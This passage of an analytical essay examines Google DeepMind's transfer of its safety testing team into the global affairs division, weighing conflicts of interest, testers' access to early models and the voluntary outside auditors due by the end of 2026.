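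The break with the past may be smaller than it sounds. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, an undated biography, describes a Google DeepMind vice-president who oversees its legal and public policy teams as well as its frontier safety and governance teams. Some of the laboratory's safety staff may therefore already have reported to a lawyer who also oversaw policy, though one who worked inside the laboratory.

### Whether distance helps

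People who want a model released control the pay, promotion and computing time of testers inside the laboratory. Moving the testers to another division removes some of that pressure, and accountants and drug regulators stay independent of the companies they check for the same reason. It was reasonable to want this separation when DeepMind was under new management and behind schedule.

The team's move to global affairs is a problem because that division has its own interests. It defends Google against lawsuits, lobbies on AI laws and maintains the company's relations with governments. How much this matters probably depends on the subject. On biological weapons, the division's interests are close to the public's, because a disaster would be ruinous for Google and officials want thorough tests. The two are more likely to conflict over research on chatbots and mental health. A finding that Gemini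 worsens some lonely users' mental health could help a plaintiff or a legislator whom some of the team's new colleagues are employed to oppose. Even if nobody suppressed such a study, a cautious manager could decline to start it.

Testers' access to a model is a separate question from whom they report to, though the dispute has conflated the two. Testers looking for dangerous knowledge need early versions of a model, with the filters off, and time to talk to the people who trained it. If they receive a nearly finished model with its filters on, they may conclude that it is safe when they have only shown that the filters usually work. Some separation from developers is useful, and Google DeepMind's assurance testers kept their questions secret from the developers for this reason, but the staff feared a separation that would keep testers from seeing the model.

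Google could have moved the team and still guaranteed its access in writing, with a fixed number of weeks before each launch and the right to see training data and failed experiments. No such guarantee is public. If Helen King, who co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, moved with the team, one of the council's two chairs now works outside the laboratory. That would make it harder for Kavukcuoglu to pressure her but easier to leave her out of meetings.

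There is little evidence yet of how the move has worked. The October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon still covered the weapons risks that the team tests for, so the testing evidently continued. Much of that work probably began before the transfer, so the next major model will be a better test. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London employees at legally binding restrictions on what they could say. If those restrictions prevent staff from describing a loss of access, outsiders may never hear of one.

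### The auditors due by the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, traces the commitment to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September.

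Google already has several internal safety teams, so the auditor is the part that could change something. An auditor with access to the records could check how often the Launch Review forum has refused a model, and whether the 90 people in global affairs receive new models early enough to test them properly. The 2025 principles would be harder to audit, because an auditor can check fairly easily whether a company has sold a weapon, but would find it very hard to check whether its executives were right that the benefits of a classified contract substantially outweighed the risks.

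A regulator backed the outside assessors of Google's privacy programme, but an auditor under a voluntary accord has much less to threaten companies with. The timetable is also odd, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would presumably check them.
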